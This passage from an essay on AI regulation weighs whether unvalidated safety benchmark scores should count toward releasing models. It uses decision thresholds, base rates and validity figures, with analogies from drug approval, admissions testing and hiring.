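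Some people who worry about exaggerated claims support the second policy. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a policy brief mainly about claims of ability, advises policymakers to ask what a company claims, what it tested and whether the two match, and to demand evidence for the claim. It doesn't say that an unvalidated score is worthless as evidence. McGregor and colleagues found that all 26 benchmarks they scored carried a significant risk of misleading users in at least one respect. They want their ratings to help people recognise when not to rely on a benchmark.

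Both sides could cite the history of drug approval. Kaur recounts that early drug regulators treated a lack of observed side effects in small trials as evidence of safety. After disasters such as thalidomide, regulators required trials large enough to support a claim of safety, but they didn't conclude that trials were uninformative.

### Unequal costs

The right policy depends on how common dangerous models are and how bad each kind of mistake would be. Schonemann and Heene make a similar point about university admissions, where a test's value depends on the share of applicants who are suitable and the share the university admits. In their example, 60 per cent of applicants are suitable, the university admits 30 per cent, and a test with a validity of 0.15 gives the right decision for 50 per cent of all applicants. They conclude that random admission would be better, at 60 per cent, but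 that is the figure for admitting everybody. Admitting 30 per cent at random would give the right decision for only 46 per cent. They also count both kinds of mistake equally, which a regulator of dangerous models shouldn't do.

Suppose the riskiest tenth of models are dangerous. With the same bell curves as before, the chance that a model is dangerous depends on its score and the benchmark's validity:

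| Model's score | No weight on the score | Validity 0.25 | Validity 0.56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.75 standard deviations on the safe side | 10% | 3.8% | 0.3% |
| Average | 10% | 9% | 6% |
| 1.75 standard deviations on the unsafe side | 10% | 19% | 36% |

If releasing a dangerous model is k times as bad as holding back a safe one, the regulator should hold a model back when its chance of being dangerous exceeds 1 ÷ (1 + k). For k = 20, the limit is 4.8 per cent. At that limit, a regulator that ignores the benchmark will hold back every model until it has other evidence. If it instead uses the benchmark and assumes a validity of 0.25, it will release the model with the excellent score.

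For k = 5, the limit is 16.7 per cent. A regulator that ignores the benchmark will release even the model with the terrible score, so ignoring scores altogether can be reckless. A regulator can avoid this by not counting good scores in a model's favour while still acting on bad ones.

A regulator who uses the score but is very unsure of its validity can also hold back a model with an excellent score. Suppose the regulator thinks the benchmark is equally likely to be useless or to have a validity of 0.56. The model's chance of being dangerous is 10 per cent in the first case and 0.3 per cent in the second, which averages to 5.2 per cent. The regulator should hold it back if k is 20 but release it if k is 10. If these beliefs are reasonable, using the score this way does at least as well on average as ignoring it.

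That argument assumes that the link between scores and harm holds once companies know that a good score earns a release. They may train their models to pass the test, and Yu and colleagues warn that fixed measures encourage such gaming. Refusing to credit unvalidated scores also gives companies a reason to share the usage data needed to validate them, which outsiders can't collect. This seems to be the best argument for the strict policy. However, the policy also delays safe models, including ones that would have given patients better advice than they get now.

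A regulator that accepts unvalidated scores should still choose its benchmark carefully. Sackett and colleagues report an average validity of 0.42 for structured job interviews and 0.38 for one type of questionnaire about applicants' backgrounds. But validity varies between workplaces, and the low end of the range is 0.18 for the interviews and 0.26 for the questionnaire. An employer who cares more about avoiding low validity than about the average might prefer the questionnaire.

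For catastrophes, the two policies lead to the same decision. If releasing a dangerous model is a thousand times as bad as holding back a safe one, the limit on the chance of danger is about 0.1 per cent. Even with a validity of 0.56, a model with the excellent score has a 0.3 per cent chance of being dangerous, so the regulator needs other evidence. For minor faults such as flattery, the two mistakes may be about equally bad. The limit is then 50 per cent, and every model in the table passes. The dispute over unvalidated benchmarks matters most for harms between these extremes.
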